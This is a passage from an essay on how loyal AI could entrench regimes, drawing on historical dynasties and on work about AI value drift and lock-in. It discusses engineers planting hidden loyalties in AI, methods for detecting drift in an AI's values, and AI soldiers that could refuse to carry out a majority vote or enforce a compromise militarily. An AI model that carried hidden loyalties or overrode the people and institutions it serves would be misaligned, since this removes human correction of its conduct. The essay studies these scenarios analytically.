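A ruler who held the only key would avoid these intrigues but make the succession more dangerous. A prince who stole the key would control the whole army at once, without winning over any officers. The ruler could leave command to the AI after his death, but then the regime's future would depend entirely on the AI's loyalty.

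Rulers would again have to choose between loyalty and competence, this time in their engineers. An engineer who can find a hidden loyalty in the AI can probably plant one too. A nervous ruler might therefore prefer mediocre engineers, but they would be less likely to notice when something was wrong.

Several other kinds of decay would matter much less because they work through human followers, such as the soldiers Ibn Khaldun described growing soft. Turchin expects educated people without posts to lead revolts. If AI did the work of officials, even more educated people would lack posts, but they would have no army to win over. AI would also replace the kind of clerks who took bribes to keep land off the Ming tax rolls, though a ruler could still exempt his relatives from tax.

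The ruling group would still decay. An able founder's grandchildren might be lazy or cruel, and perfectly obedient AI would carry out orders that human officials might have delayed or refused. Ministers with a veto could keep blocking abler replacements. In the past, such failings could eventually bring down a regime by ruining its army or treasury. If AI kept both in good order, the regime could govern worse and worse for centuries without becoming easier to overthrow.

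A regime that automates only its surveillance would still depend on followers. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but it still needed gunmen willing to shoot to survive the protests of January 2026, the largest it had faced since 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

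### Can an AI's values stay the same?

A regime could also change without any struggle for power if its AI's goals gradually shifted. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could perhaps shield an AI from most of these influences, but a useful AI has to keep learning about the world. That learning could change its goals if they are mixed up with its habits and concepts, as human values seem to be, but should not if they are stored separately from everything else it knows.

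Finnveden and colleagues would limit drift in an AI's values by resetting the AI often and consulting original copies of it. To tell a change of values from a sensible response to new facts, they suggest giving an original copy an honest summary of what the more experienced AI now intends. If the original is confident that the plan breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced AI's values have probably drifted. It is also a bad sign if copies reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

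One proposed safeguard against random changes is a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each system has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, a vote among three goes wrong less than 1% of the time. But voting would make a bad argument more dangerous if it were more likely than not to persuade each system. An argument with a 60% chance of persuading each system would win a vote among three about 65% of the time and a vote among 101 about 98% of the time. A regime would still have to keep its AI away from such arguments.

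Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could use such methods to remove almost all the internal drift it wanted to, though they cannot rule out every cause of drift. They also think institutions that took philosophy seriously might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. In that case, only a regime that refused to think about some questions could keep different values.

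Keeping an AI's values fixed could itself cause decay. An AI that strictly followed Zhu Yuanzhang's order to pay his descendants stipends would have kept paying however large the family grew. If it had cut the stipends to save the dynasty, his written instructions would not have shown whether it was serving his real purpose or betraying him.

### Permanent rules that allow change

A permanent institution could still allow correction if it kept a way to change governments. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI soldiers could put down every coup but obey whoever had won the last election. People could then replace their government every few years without ever being able to overthrow the constitution.

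This would meet Popper's demand that people be able to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. It might also deal with a weakness he conceded, that a majority can vote to abolish its own democratic institutions, because the AI could refuse to carry out such a vote.

The founders would have to be careful about what they made permanent. If they had AI enforce "one person, one vote", they would need to decide whether AI systems counted as people. Counting them would mean a party could win every election by copying its AI supporters, while excluding them might let a small human minority rule forever over a much larger population of thinking machines. The founders could let later generations amend the rules, but a would-be dictator could try to use the same procedure.

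It is harder to see why an already secure regime would adopt such rules. Rulers have often granted reforms because they feared revolt, as Britain's did in 1832, and an AI army would remove that fear. A secure ruler could still reform his own government, as Xi says the Chinese Communist Party does through "self-revolution", but he would decide how far the reform went.

A ruler backed by loyal AI might still allow free speech. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution with loyal AI would have little reason to control what people said, since its critics could not threaten it. Free speech would also give the regime more honest information about what people thought. A ruler who wanted to govern well could then learn about his mistakes and correct them, but nobody could force him to.

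Many dictators cling to office because they expect prison or death if they leave. AI guards that nobody else could command would make retirement safer and might persuade some of them to step down, though a dictator who simply enjoyed power would still have no reason to go.

The best time to create such rules is probably before anyone's hold on power is secure. If several groups each fear that another will take over, they may all prefer a shared constitution to a gamble on winning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise and give it the military power to do so, which would prevent either side from later breaking its word. But each group can insist on a compromise only while it is strong enough to threaten the others, and once one group has far better AI than the rest, it no longer needs their agreement.
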